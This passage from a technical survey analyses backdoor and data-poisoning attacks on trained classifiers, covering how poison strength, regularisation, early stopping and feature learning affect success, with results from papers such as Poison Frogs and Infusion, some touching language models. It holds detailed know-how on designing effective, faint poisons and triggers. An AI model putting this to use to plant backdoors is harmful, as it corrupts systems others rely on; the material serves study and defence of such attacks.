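Hayase and Oh designed their poisons for a kernel regression without a penalty, so √(2λ) is zero. In that model, only the higher-order terms, the loss from overshooting, and the side effects on clean pictures set a lower limit on the length.

### Regularisation in trained classifiers

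In *Backdoor Learning Curves*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021) report experiments that support the idea that a penalty can suppress a backdoor while leaving clean accuracy high. They gave the poisoned examples a weight β in the training loss, raised it from 0 to 1, and tracked the loss on triggered test images. In a two-dimensional example, a strongly regularised classifier learned the backdoor only when β reached 1, whereas a weakly regularised one learned it at a low β.

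The ridge formula behaves similarly, as the earlier calculation with a partly weighted poison suggests. Beside a clean twin, the poison reaches half its full effect at a weight of about a third when the penalty is much larger than ‖u_p‖², but at a weight of less than 1% when ‖u_p‖² is a hundred times the penalty.

Cinà and colleagues then trained linear and kernel classifiers on pairs of classes from three image collections, with 1,500 training images per pair. They found a range of settings in which the classifiers were accurate on clean images and the backdoor failed. They argue that learning a backdoor requires a much more complex decision function, which strong regularisation prevents. In the feature-space picture, this happens when 2λ is well above ‖u_p‖² but well below ‖b‖². The penalty then suppresses the weight on faint stripes and barely affects the weights on features that distinguish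 trucks from deer. A bold trigger would bring ‖u_p‖² closer to ‖b‖² and leave little room for such a λ.

More regularisation sometimes helps the attacker, however. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (Granziol and Flynn, 2025) analyses ridge regression on Gaussian data with a fraction θ of poisoned examples. The average weight along the trigger falls as the penalty grows, as in the formula above. Yet when about 1% of the examples were poisoned and the ratio of features to examples was like that of MNIST, a larger penalty tended to make the attack more successful. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments with normal learning rates and few poisons, lowering the weight decay, a penalty on the network's weights, also made the attack less successful.

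Their theory explains how this can happen. The clean labels in their model have no relation to the features, so clean predictions scatter randomly around zero and half of the triggered inputs get the attacker's label by chance. A larger penalty reduces both this scatter and the shift from the trigger, and the attack's success depends on their ratio. In the truck example, the clean prediction stays near −1 because it depends on large features, so a smaller shift always means a weaker attack. Real classifiers probably fall between these cases. Weight decay in a network also differs from the ridge penalty here, because it pulls the weights towards zero rather than towards the point around which the network was linearised.

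A best length can also arise without a penalty. In Granziol and Flynn's model, with fewer features than examples and λ approaching zero, the average weight along the trigger approaches 2αθ / (1 + α²θ), where α is the trigger's strength in training and θ is the fraction of examples poisoned. This weight is largest when α = 1/√θ, which is 10 when 1% of the examples are poisoned. The clean data vary along the trigger's direction, so a large weight there adds noise to the clean predictions and raises the training loss, which limits the weight much as a penalty would.

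Flynn and colleagues proved that their more general model has a single best training strength when the test trigger is fixed and unrelated to the class difference. They also found a single best strength in their ResNet-18 experiments. The most damaging trigger directions were those in which the clean data varied least, because those directions have little noise to limit the weight.

In both models, the best strength grows roughly like one over the square root of the poisoned fraction, so each poison should be stronger when there are fewer of them. But Hayase and Oh measured perturbations that shrank as they allowed fewer poisons. The difference may arise because, in a kernel model with millions of features, exact fitting and no penalty, a poison can use directions in which no clean training picture varies, so nothing restrains the weight in those directions. In the Gaussian models, every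 direction already contains clean variation, which masks a few faint poisons.

### Stopping training early

Many practitioners stop training before the model fits every label. This has nearly the same effect as a penalty, because the model learns the difference between the poison and its twin very slowly.

Suppose the model starts with predictions of zero and trains on the clean data and the poison together by gradient descent with tiny steps. Measure time so that the constant of proportionality in the earlier formula for gradient descent on squared loss is 1. For the twin and the poison, the kernel table is

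| | Twin | Poison |
|---|---|---|
| Twin | ‖b‖² | ‖b‖² |
| Poison | ‖b‖² | ‖b‖² + ‖u_p‖² |

Its two eigenvalues are the rates at which training corrects two combinations of errors. The larger, about 2‖b‖², is the rate for the average of the two predictions. The smaller is the rate for the difference between them, which creates the backdoor. The product of the eigenvalues is the determinant, ‖b‖²‖u_p‖², so the smaller one is about ‖u_p‖²/2.

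If b has length 10 and u_p has length 0.1, these rates are 200 and 0.005. Other clean pictures with features of length 10 have a rate of 100, so their errors fall to a thousandth of the starting value in 0.07 units of time. The gap between the poison and its twin takes 139 units to reach half its final size. The model can therefore finish fitting the clean pictures long before it has learned much about the stripes.

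After time t, the weight along the stripes is

w = 2(1 − e^(−‖u_p‖²t/2)) / ‖u_p‖.

For very faint stripes this is about ‖u_p‖t, so t corresponds to 1/λ. The best length is about 1.59/√t, and no poison can flip the prediction for a truck whose alignment is below about 1.11/√t. With the ridge penalty, both values are √(2λ), or about 1.41√λ. For the truck with an alignment of 0.1, training must last at least 123 units before any single poison can flip its prediction.

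Hayase and Oh trained the network behind their kernel for 500 epochs (passes through the data), until its loss fell below one ten-millionth, and their regression fits every label exactly. Their poisons are therefore designed for a model trained without early stopping. Stopping the victim model's training early would weaken the faintest poisons most.

Longer training strengthened the attack in Granziol's experiments on a deep residual network. These experiments poisoned 2% of the data and added a penalty on how sharply the loss changes with the input pixels. At the strongest of the three penalties, extending training from 90 to 450 epochs raised the attack success rate from 6.6% to 70.7%, while clean accuracy rose by only about four percentage points. At the weakest, the attack success rate rose from 82.1% to 88.2%. These results agree with the calculation, but they do not isolate the effect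 of stopping time, because the longer runs also kept the learning rate high for more epochs.

### Longer poisons with larger triggers

The analysis so far has kept the trigger fixed. Peinemann and colleagues let the attacker choose both the poison, x_p, and the trigger, which is a multiple of the poison, αx_p. A longer poison then comes with a longer trigger.

With a clean twin and a trigger whose projected perturbation is α times the poison's, the ridge formula becomes

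A ≈ α‖u_p‖² / (‖u_p‖² + 2λ).

This quantity always increases with ‖u_p‖ and approaches α. A longer poison requires less weight per unit of stripe, but the trigger contains proportionately more stripe. These two effects cancel, leaving only the reduced influence of the penalty. If the poison and the trigger use the same stripes, α is 1 and the attack succeeds whenever ‖u_p‖ exceeds √(2λ). This minimum length for success is the same as the best length against a fixed trigger.

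In their attack, Peinemann and colleagues draw a random direction in the input space and place the poison at a distance r along it, with label 1. The poison has no clean counterpart. In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to every training example, so the clean data have little influence on the prediction along that direction.

Their Theorem 1 covers linear classifiers trained with the hinge loss and a ridge penalty. The constant C multiplies the loss on the data, so a larger C means a weaker penalty. Let R be the greatest length of any input, n the number of training examples, and τ a bound on the cosine of the angle between the poison and every training example. The poisoned model gives the attacker's label to every triggered input if

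r > ½(nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C)).

The proof is by contradiction. If the trained model's prediction at the poison were below 1, the poison would still contribute −Cr² to the gradient of the loss along x_p. The clean examples can contribute at most CnτRr in the other direction, and the penalty less than 1. When r satisfies the inequality, the poison's contribution is larger in magnitude than both together, so the gradient cannot be zero, as it must be at the optimum. The trained model's prediction at the poison is therefore at least 1. If clean predictions lie between −B and B, adding B copies of the poison to an input raises its prediction by at least B, which is enough to make it nonnegative.

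The bound holds only with high probability, because τ depends on the random direction. It is also very conservative, because it assumes the worst case, in which every clean example opposes the poison with the largest possible cosine. In practice, the clean examples' contributions partly cancel, and examples classified with a sufficient margin contribute nothing. For 2,000 training examples with 57 attributes each, a 99% guarantee requires τ to be about 0.56, so the poison has to be more than 1,100 times as long as the longest clean example.

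If the attacker knows a direction that clean data never use, τ can be zero and the condition becomes r > 1/√C. The training problem along the poison then has an exact solution, in which the weight is Cr below the threshold and 1/r above it. The weight is therefore largest at r = 1/√C, which is the best poison size for an attacker with a fixed trigger, but a larger poison is just as effective if the attacker scales the trigger with it.

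Linear regression with squared loss needs a longer poison, because the poison's contribution to the gradient fades as the prediction approaches its label. To bring the prediction within φ of a label B, Peinemann and colleagues require r > √(φ(B − φ)) / (φ√C) in an unused direction. For B = 1, φ = 0.1 and C = 1, this is 3, compared with 1 for the hinge loss. (The exact requirement is about 2.1. Their gradient omits a factor of 2, which makes the bound safer than necessary.)

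Their extension to ReLU networks also depends on a quadratic term outgrowing a linear one. Theorem 4 assumes squared loss, very wide layers and weight matrices that stay close to their random starting values. Under those conditions, the poison's influence on its own prediction grows roughly like r², while the opposing influence of the clean data grows at most like r. A long enough poison therefore brings its own prediction close to 1, and a sufficiently large trigger then extends this effect to other inputs, as described earlier. Weights typically stay close to their starting values in lazy training, where Peinemann and colleagues say their results are particularly relevant.

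### What the attacker must know

Hayase and Oh's algorithm computes kernels between the poison and individual training pictures, so it needs many of those pictures. Peinemann and colleagues' attacker needs none of them, only the following:

- a bound R on the length of inputs
- the number of training examples, the learning algorithm and the penalty
- the model's architecture and the range of its outputs

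For a ReLU network, the attacker must also know how quickly the trained model's output can change near the poison. For regression, where the attacker wants an exact value and not just a sign, the theorem assumes the attacker can query the poisoned model and adjust the trigger for each input.

An attacker who does not know the clean pictures needs a larger poison, because only someone who knows them can place a small poison close to one.

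### Results on seven datasets

Peinemann and colleagues tested the attack on two regression tasks and five classification tasks:

| Dataset | Task | Training examples | Size of each example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | spam or legitimate email | about 2,000 | 57 attributes |
| Phishing | phishing or legitimate website | about 5,000 | 30 attributes |
| Covertype | odd or even forest type | about 50,000 | 54 attributes |
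| MNIST | odd or even digit | 1,000 | 28 × 28 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | vehicle or animal | 50,000 | 32 × 32 colour pixels |
| Parkinsons | motor impairment from voice | about 2,000 | 19 attributes |
| Abalone | age of a shellfish | about 2,000 | 8 attributes |

The experiments used ReLU networks with three hidden layers on MNIST and Covertype and five on CIFAR-10. In the classification tasks, attacks with a single poison had a 100% success rate. In the regression tasks, the attack was less accurate when the attacker had to estimate predictions from labels instead of querying the model. A longer poison reduced this disadvantage because the model's prediction for it was closer to the known label.

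The poisons could be far shorter than the theorems require. On Spambase, CIFAR-10 and Parkinsons, the poison was no longer than the longest clean example. On Spambase, the trigger was also no longer than that, so neither the poison nor the trigger would stand out by size alone.

On CIFAR-10, the trigger's norm was about four times that of the largest clean image. Adding the trigger to a photograph produces an image that is mostly trigger, which makes the 100% success rate less surprising and the attack less useful where anyone inspects the inputs. Peinemann and colleagues explicitly leave detection aside, and their result shows that one poison is enough if the attacker may use a large trigger. It does not show that one is enough with a trigger a person would overlook, such as faint stripes.

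### Copies of the poison

An attacker who cannot lengthen the poison or the trigger might add the same poison several times. In Granziol's model of a tight cluster, where the clean data have a negligible effect, m copies at a point ζ with the label y_t change the prediction at the triggered input x₀ by

k(x₀, ζ) × y_t × m / (nλ + k_ζm),

where k_ζ = k(ζ, ζ) and the penalty appears as nλ because he averages the loss over n examples. The last factor is the gain. It grows in proportion to m at first and then levels off at 1/k_ζ. With nλ = 10 and k_ζ = 1, one copy has a gain of 0.09, ten copies 0.5 and a hundred 0.91. Copies therefore help only as long as the penalty prevents the model from fitting the poison.

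Granziol calls a poison a "near-clone" when it lies close to the triggered input. Hayase and Oh's poison lies close to a clean picture with the opposite label. The kernel between the poison and that picture is almost as large as k_ζ, so Granziol's assumption that the clean data are negligible fails here. With the Gaussian kernel he uses, his formula gives the largest effect when the poison coincides with the triggered input.

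Adding the clean twin back changes how much copies can help. With m copies of the poison and k copies of its correctly labelled twin, the same calculation as before gives

A ≈ a‖u_p‖ / (‖u_p‖² + λ(1/m + 1/k)).

Copying only the poison reduces the penalty term from 2λ to λ at best, because the model can still fit the poisons by fitting the single clean picture less well. For λ = 0.01, this lowers the value that the alignment must exceed from 0.141 to 0.1, so the attacker cannot flip the prediction for the truck with an alignment of 0.1, however many copies they add. Three copies of the poison and three of the clean twin lower this value to 0.082, and a poison of the right length then flips that truck's prediction.

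## Tests of the analysis on trained image classifiers

In October 2022, Hayase and Oh published their analysis and its first test on real networks. They used equation 4 to choose striped training pictures, optimised the pixels against an empirical NTK, and then trained an ordinary network on the clean and poisoned pictures.

The optimisation took between five and twelve hours on four data-centre GPUs. The attacked network was a WideResNet, a type of residual network. It lacked batch normalisation, a standard component, because the kernel software did not support it. The attack success rate was measured on CIFAR-10's own test set, which was not used to design the attack.

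The experiments used trucks and deer as a demanding case because earlier work had found this pair relatively difficult to backdoor. The baseline was networks trained on random poisons, which were randomly chosen trucks with full-strength stripes and the label "deer".

### One poison

With one optimised poison, the kernel model labelled 85.2% of striped test trucks as deer, while the trained network labelled only 11.0% as deer. The network's rate was 5.5% without poison and 5.9% with one random poison. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test trucks, so the optimised poison caused the network to mislabel about 55 more trucks as deer than it did without poison.

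Even those 55 are uncertain, because the published tables have no error bars and two networks trained on identical data with different random seeds already disagree about some pictures.

The attack did far better on a ConvNeXt, a more recent image network with about 28 million weights, when the network was trained from scratch to tell slot machines from Australian terriers. One optimised poison made it label all 50 triggered pictures of slot machines as terriers. With one random poison it mislabelled 46% of them, and with no poison 10%. When a ConvNeXt already pretrained on ImageNet was fine-tuned instead, a single poison flipped none of the 50 pictures, whether optimised or random.

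A single example can therefore backdoor a trained network, but the outcome depends heavily on the network. The from-scratch result supports the formula less than it appears to, because an unoptimised image already worked almost half the time. The pretrained result is harder to reconcile with the formula, because fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a little, which is when a linear model should be most accurate. However, the paper reports only the network's ASR for ConvNeXt, not the kernel model's, so the poison may have failed in the kernel model too.

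### From three poisons to thirty

With more poisoned training points, the kernel model predicted the WideResNet's behaviour much more accurately. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on striped test trucks, in per cent.

| Poisons | Kernel model | Network | Network, random poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.2 | 11.0 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 92.8 | 35.2 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 95.2 | 72.1 | 21.3 |
| 30 | 96.4 | 90.7 | 49.6 |

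The gap between the kernel model and the network shrank from 74 percentage points to 6. It took 300 random poisons to reach 89.3%, roughly the same result as 30 optimised ones. The pretrained ConvNeXt also became vulnerable with a few poisons. Three optimised poisons flipped the predictions on 60% of the pictures (16% for random poisons), ten flipped 96% (74%), and thirty flipped all of them (92%).

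The transfer ratio may explain why the gap is widest for one poison. The fewer poisons the optimiser had, the fainter it made them, and even a small error in the features can greatly weaken a faint poison. Suppose a slight difference between the attacked network's features and the kernel model's adds a component of length 0.3 to the poison's residual features u_p, perpendicular to u_p and the other relevant vectors. If u_p has length 1, the self-coupling rises from 1 to 1.09 and the poison loses 8% of its effect. If u_p has length 0.1, the self-coupling rises from 0.01 to 0.10 and the poison loses 90%. Features that change during training could cause such a difference. Stopping training before an exact fit would also weaken the faintest poisons most.

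The network's prediction for the poison would help distinguish these causes. If training stopped too early, the network would not yet predict the label the attacker gave the poison. If the features had shifted, the network could fit that label perfectly, yet stripes on other trucks would have no effect on its predictions. Hayase and Oh do not report what the network predicted for the poison.

### What the attack needed

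Each run of the ablation study removed or replaced one part of the attack, used ten poisons, and trained the WideResNet on the resulting data.

| Version of the attack | ASR in the network (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete attack | 72.1 |
| Optimiser starts from random noise | 12.0 |
| Chosen striped pictures, no optimisation | 16.2 |
| Kernel computed at random initial weights | 11.3 |
| Kernel of an infinitely wide network | 23.1 |

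The second row shows that ten poisons that began as noise had almost no effect on the network. In the kernel model, a single such poison worked very well, as the comparison with the Laplace kernel showed. The network result agrees with the earlier argument that a poison needs its clean twin in the training set.

The results in the third row are less favourable to the formula. These pictures ranked highest as starting points under Equation 4, but without further optimisation they did no better than random striped trucks, which reached 21.3%. Most of the attack's strength in the network came from the later changes to the pixels.

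The poisons in the last two rows worked on the kernel models they were designed with, but failed on the network because neither kernel resembled it closely enough. Hayase and Oh also computed the empirical NTK at different stages of training on clean data. The ASR in the network rose sharply when they used the kernel from after one epoch, and kept rising with later kernels until convergence. The linear model is therefore useful only with features that a network has already learned from the data.

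### Two figures for ten poisons

The paper reports two different results for ten optimised poisons. The main experiment and the ablation give an ASR of 72.1%. Another experiment varies how much of the data the attacker knows, and gives 96.3% when the attacker knows all of it, which should be the same case. The ASR falls to 94.7% when the attacker knows three quarters of the data, 78.5% for half and 73.4% for a quarter, which is still slightly higher than the fully informed attacker achieves in the main experiment.

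The paper does not explain the difference. The network trained on "the full data" in the partial-knowledge experiment but on 80% of CIFAR-10's training images in the main experiment, so the set-ups may have differed. Random seeds could also have contributed.

If nominally equal experiments can differ by 24 points, small differences between the other figures are weak evidence. These include the difference between pictures chosen with equation 4 and random ones, and the rise from 5.5% to 11.0% for one poison. Ten optimised poisons outperformed ten random ones by about 50 points even on the lower figure, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

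### Did the perturbations shrink?

For the striped trigger, the poisons became fainter when there were fewer of them, as the analysis predicts. The optimised perturbations still looked like the trigger, but with lower contrast and some irregularities.

This confirms that the analysis describes the kernel attack. It is weak evidence about trained networks, because the optimiser had fixed the size of each perturbation before any network was trained on it. The ablation is closer to a test on trained networks, since the optimiser's changes raised the network's ASR from 16.2% to 72.1%. But the optimiser changed both the pattern and the contrast of the stripes, and either could have caused the increase. A cleaner experiment would vary only the contrast of one striped truck and train several networks at each level.

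The patch trigger, a checkered square of 3 × 3 pixels placed at a random position in the picture, did not behave as predicted. The optimiser partly faded the square on some poisons and left it unchanged on others. Hayase and Oh suspect that the optimiser got stuck near some of its starting images. Their results for the kernel model support this. On the pictures used for the design, the ASR fell from 99.9% with three poisons to 93.8% with thirty, although a larger budget should make the attack easier.

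The patch attack was also weaker in the network:

| Poisons | Kernel model | Network | Network, random poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74.1 | 13.8 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 79.8 | 36.0 | 9.8 |
| 30 | 82.3 | 65.5 | 20.6 |

Without any poison, the network labelled 6.2% of patched trucks as deer. A stuck optimiser may not be the only explanation. A poison with the square in one corner has to align with test pictures that have the square elsewhere, whereas stripes across the whole image avoid this problem. A square also changes a few pixels by a large amount, so a first-order expansion approximates its effect less accurately.

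### Why trucks near the training data resisted

With few poisons, the attack on the network worked less well on the trucks that Hayase and Oh had used to design the poisons than on new trucks. They did not explain why predictions near training points would be harder to influence.

| Poisons | Design trucks (%) | New trucks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 11.0 |
| 3 | 5.6 | 35.2 |
| 10 | 65.2 | 72.1 |
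| 30 | 94.2 | 90.7 |

The poisoned network reportedly did not train on the design trucks, but its low error rate on them makes this doubtful. It mistook only 0.2% of them for deer, while an unpoisoned network makes that mistake on 5.5% of unseen striped trucks. Such a low error rate is typical of pictures that a network has trained on. The patch experiment has the same oddity, with an error rate of 0.9% on the design trucks after three poisons, compared with 6.2% on new trucks after none.

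If the network did train on these trucks, the size of its margins could explain most of the pattern. Suppose the poison has a transfer ratio of only 0.1 in the network, so that it raises predictions by about 0.2. Only trucks with predictions already between −0.2 and zero would then be misclassified. After training, a network's predictions for its training trucks are nearly all close to −1, and adding faint stripes to the pictures does not change them much. Its predictions for new trucks are more spread out, and some are just below zero. A weak poison can therefore flip a few new trucks but almost no training trucks. With 30 poisons, the shift is large enough to flip both, so the difference disappears.

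This reading casts some doubt on the analysis, because a single poison had practically no effect on the network in the one experiment that seems to satisfy the analysis's assumption about the triggered input's base point.

### The same update in active learning

A direct test of equation 4 would add one point to a network's training data, retrain with many random seeds, and compare the average shift in each prediction with the calculated shift. Zhang and Zhang's experiments on removing single images, described earlier, come closest, but were limited to very wide two-layer networks. Work on larger networks has mostly tested the update indirectly.

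Mohamadi and colleagues used the linearised analysis to choose which pictures to label. On handwritten digits, they began with 100 labelled pictures and added 20 in each round, choosing those whose addition would most change the predictions on other pictures. Selection with the empirical neural tangent kernel produced more accurate networks than random selection. It also produced more accurate networks than retraining for 15 epochs on each candidate, perhaps because 15 epochs were too few for the network to converge.

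The choice of kernel mattered here too. Neither the kernel of an infinitely wide network nor a single gradient step on each candidate beat random selection. Together with the ablation, these results give good reason to compute the kernel at trained weights.

They also proved that an infinitely wide network trained on the old data and then on the enlarged set makes the same predictions as one trained on the enlarged set from the start. This would justify expanding around a clean network's weights even when the victim trains from scratch, but the result depends on the kernel staying constant.

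Their test is much easier for the analysis than a poisoning attack would be. They needed only a rough ranking of the candidates to choose a picture, not an accurate prediction for any one of them. They also gave each candidate the network's most probable label, which keeps the label error small, whereas a poison has the opposite label and the largest error available.

### Matching predictions without matching single points

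An accurate kernel model may still misjudge the effect of one training example. In *On the Low Rank Theory of Data Shapley*, Shin, Rho and Kang (2026) examined this problem for Data Shapley values. An example's Data Shapley value is the average change in a model's performance when the example is added to each of many subsets of the other training data. Fine-tuning a network on every subset would take too much computation, so an existing method uses regression with the empirical NTK instead. Shin, Rho and Kang asked whether approximations of that kernel that need less computation preserve the values.

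In a test on 2,000 film reviews with the language model BERT, two approximations had similar prediction errors, but one gave clearly less reliable values for individual examples. Shin and colleagues also proved that an approximation can match the full model's predictions exactly and still give substantially wrong values for some examples.

In the striped-truck example, a kernel that dropped the stripe feature would leave every clean prediction unchanged, but regression with it could never learn the backdoor. High accuracy on clean pictures is therefore no evidence that a kernel model gets a poison's effect right. The comparisons in this study were all with the full kernel, not with retrained networks, so the error between kernel and network has not been measured.

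### First-order predictions through a whole training run

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) give every training example a weight, 1 if it is present and 0 if it is removed, and differentiate the loss on a test picture with respect to these weights through every step of training. This method does not assume fixed features, but for each test picture it takes three to five times as much computation as training the network.

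They then removed random sets of 1% of the training data, retrained, and compared the actual losses with the predicted ones. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation was 0.96, compared with at most about 0.25 for two established methods that rely on gradients at saved weights.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement with ten random seeds and found somewhat lower correlations of 0.91 for removing 1% of the data and 0.78 for removing 5%. Both correlations were above 0.99 for a small language model fine-tuned on 2,048 pieces of text.

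These results are encouraging for first-order methods but less so for the feature-space analysis, because its linear model also relies on gradients at one set of weights. The comparison is a little unfair to the older methods, which aim to predict the average over different initial weights and data orders, because Ilyas and Engstrom kept both the same in every run. An attacker usually cannot control the initial weights or data order, so some of the variation between networks cannot be predicted from the data.

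A high correlation for random removals also does not show that the predictions hold for a single poison. A random 1% of the training set contains 500 pictures, most of which have little effect on their own, so their combined effect is close to linear in their weights. The effect of a faint poison is far from linear in its weight, even in the kernel model, as the comparison with influence functions showed. *Delta-Influence* reports that the two older methods often fail to trace a poisoned model's behaviour back to the poisons, as expected from the algebra for a poison that the model has fitted.

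### Poisons designed with influence functions

In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used first-order estimates to design an attack. For a given test picture and target class, they found the 100 most useful of 45,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, changed their pixels slightly without touching the labels, and retrained a small residual network for one epoch, starting from its ninth-epoch checkpoint. They did this for 200 test pictures and all ten classes.

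As the first-order estimates predicted, the probability of the target class rose in all 2,000 trials. The average increase was 23 percentage points. The share of trials in which the network chose the target class rose from 10% to 37%. It started at 10% because each picture's ten targets include the class that the network already predicts. In the other 1,800 trials, the increase was large enough to change the network's answer to the target class in 547 (30%).

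One baseline comes close to testing a single poisoned point. It replaces one training picture with a copy of the test picture, labelled with the target class. In the kernel model, this poison has a transfer ratio of exactly 1, so the prediction for the test picture should move all the way to the attacker's label. After one epoch of retraining, the copy had much less effect than the 100 subtle edits. The network had seen the copy only once, in a batch of 16, and one training step is far from an exact fit. A hundred copies had more effect than the edits.

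The attack was much weaker on language models. On a small model trained on children's stories, it changed the top-ranked token at about 0.1% of the positions tested. *From Reweighting to Rewriting (2026)* likewise describes its reliable effects as limited to images.

Rosser and colleagues also varied the epoch at which retraining began, from the ninth back to the start. The attack generally became weaker the earlier retraining began. Every run ended at epoch ten, so the total length of training was the same. If the features had stayed fixed, more training on the altered pictures should not have weakened the attack. But starting earlier meant the weights could move further from the point at which the estimates had been computed, and a first-order estimate becomes less accurate with that distance.

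## Networks whose features change during training

The transfer ratio uses the same feature map φ before and after the poison is added. When all of a network's layers are trained, φ can change, because fitting the poison can alter the features of every picture, including the poison's own. This can cause an attack that works perfectly on fixed features to fail, or make an attack much easier by giving the network a feature that responds to the trigger.

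### A poison with the target's features

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, attacked single test pictures without any trigger. Suppose an attacker wants a network to classify one particular photograph of a fish, t, as a dog. The attacker takes a photograph of a dog, b, and searches for the picture x that minimises

‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

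Here φ(x) is the list of activations in the network's last hidden layer. In this attack, called a feature collision, the first term pulls the picture's features towards those of the fish, and the second keeps its pixels close to the dog's. The result still looks like a dog, so an honest person will label it "dog" and the attacker doesn't need to control the labels.

If the collision is perfect, the transfer ratio is exactly 1. The label error is also large, because the clean model predicts "fish" from the poison's fish-like features, while the poison's label is "dog", which a person would call correct. Retraining moves the prediction for the poison to "dog", and the prediction for the real fish moves with it. An imperfect collision works nearly as well, since the ratio differs from 1 by at most the remaining distance between the two feature vectors, measured after the residual projection,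 divided by the poison's height.

Shafahi and colleagues' experiment came close to these conditions. They retrained only the last layer of InceptionV3, a network already trained on ImageNet photographs, to separate dogs from fish. They attacked each of 1,099 test pictures separately, adding one poisoned picture to 1,800 clean training pictures, and every attack succeeded. The median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%, while overall test accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average. Koh and Liang's earlier attack, which used influence functions, had succeeded on 57% of targets in the same task.

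The last layer had 2,048 features for 1,801 training pictures, so it could fit every label. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the attack's perfect success rate to this, and warn that attackers can't expect such a rate in general.

### The same attack with every layer trained

"Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks" then describes an attack on a small version of AlexNet, an early image network, on CIFAR-10. The network started from weights already trained on clean data, and this time all its layers continued training. The target was an image of an airplane, and the poison was a doctored image of a frog whose features overlapped with the airplane's.

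The attack failed, because after ten epochs the poison's features were back among those of the other frogs, and the airplane's were still among those of the other airplanes. The boundary in the last layer had barely moved, whereas in the dog-and-fish experiment it had turned by 23 degrees on average. Shafahi and colleagues, whose detailed evidence comes from one pair of pictures, conclude that the early layers had changed so that the poison and the airplane no longer had similar features, which the attack relied on.

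A simple network shows how the two pictures separate. Let f(x) = qᵀWx, where W is the first layer and q the second. The gradient with respect to q is Wx, and the gradient with respect to W is qxᵀ, so the neural tangent kernel is

K(x, x′) = (Wx)ᵀ(Wx′) + ‖q‖² xᵀx′.

A collision makes Wx the same for the poison and the target, but the second term compares their pixels, which can still differ. Suppose ‖q‖² = 4, and the frog and the airplane are perpendicular pixel vectors of length 1 whose hidden features coincide and also have length 1. Ignoring the clean data, the ratio is 1 when only the last layer is trained and 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 when both layers are. With both layers trained, a label error of 2 therefore moves the airplane's prediction only from −1 to −0.6.

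This calculation holds the gradient features fixed, so part of the failure may come from analysing only the last layer's features rather than from a change in the full set of gradient features. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations, although the poison's return to the frogs shows that the last layer's features did change.

Shafahi and colleagues made the attack work again by blending the target into each poison at 30% opacity. In the simple network, the poison's pixels become 0.7 times the frog plus 0.3 times the airplane. If the hidden features still coincide, the ratio rises to (1 + 4 × 0.3)/(1 + 4 × 0.58) = 0.66, which is enough to flip the prediction.

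Attacking the real network took more than this. With about 50 such poisons, each made from a different picture, the attack made the network classify a bird as a dog in about 60% of trials. For airplanes and frogs, 50 poisons succeeded on 53% of randomly chosen targets and on 70% of the airplanes that the clean network had classified least confidently. Unlike in the last-layer attack, the decision boundary stayed where it was, and training moved the target's features across it along with those of the poisons.

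### A neuron that learns the trigger

Feature learning protected the network in the frog experiment, but Seddik and Seddik (2026) found the opposite effect in a model small enough to solve exactly. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* examines how strong a trigger must be when the attacker can poison only a small share of the data.

The data are two Gaussian clouds, one for each class, centred at a distance S on either side of the origin. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, say the trucks, shifts those examples by α in the trigger direction v, and relabels them as deer. If the classes are the same size, the poisoned examples make up π/2 of all the data. The main results are for a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes. For simplicity, let the noise have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, so that α is the size of the shift in standard deviations.

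The model is a quadratic neuron,

f(x) = wᵀx + (β/2)(uᵀx)² + c,

trained with squared loss. Setting β to zero leaves an ordinary linear classifier, which represents fixed features. To represent feature learning, Seddik and Seddik point u along the trigger and train w, β and c.

Start with the linear classifier, and write t for an example's position along the trigger direction. In the clean data, t averages zero and has variance 1. The poisons have an average t of α, and they all share roughly the same label error, because the clean model takes them for trucks. When poisons are rare, least squares gives t a weight equal to the average of t times the error over all the data, which is (π/2)α × label error. A triggered truck also has t near α, so its prediction rises by

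(π/2)α² × label error.

One factor of α comes from learning the weight and the other from applying it to the test picture.

The quadratic neuron can also use t². Among clean examples, t² has variance 2, and the poisons raise its average by α². The same calculation gives t² a weight of (π/4)α² × label error. At a triggered truck, t² is larger by α² as well, so the prediction rises by a further

(π/4)α⁴ × label error.

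The attack's effect levels off as the attack gets stronger, because the poisons add to the variance of t and t². In the limit of rare poisons and strong triggers, the fraction of the label error that reaches a triggered truck is πα²/(2 + πα²) for the linear model and πα⁴/(4 + πα⁴) for the quadratic model. To keep the attack equally successful as π falls, the attacker must therefore hold πα² or πα⁴ constant, so the required trigger strength grows like π^(−1/2) with fixed features and π^(−1/4) with the learned feature.

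Reducing π by a factor of 100 thus requires a trigger ten times as strong in the linear model, but only about 3.2 times as strong in the quadratic model. The table uses the limiting formulas for both models, assuming a 90% attack success rate and classes that a clean model separates with 93% accuracy (S = 1.5).

| Fraction π | α, linear model | α, quadratic neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6.0 |
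| 0.01% | 251 | 19 |
| 0.0001% | 2,507 | 60 |

The advantage depends on a strong trigger, because the t² term contributes more than the linear term only when α exceeds √2, or about 1.4 standard deviations of the noise. To first order in π, clean accuracy does not change in either model, because the changes for the two classes cancel.

### How far the budget curves reach

The paper compares models with and without the learned trigger detector on the handwritten digits 3 and 8 from MNIST. With 1% of one class poisoned and α = 1, the attack success rate was 0.97 with the detector and 0.15 without it. Clean accuracy also differed, at 0.97 with the detector and 0.85 without it, although the theory predicts the same value for both models. The models must have differed in some other way too, so the full gap in attack success can't be attributed to the detector.

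The synthetic data give a fairer comparison, because both models had a clean accuracy of 0.93. At the same 1%, a trigger of strength 5 succeeded 70% of the time with the learned feature and 33% without it. A trigger of strength 1 succeeded 8% of the time in both cases, as expected if squaring helps only with strong triggers.

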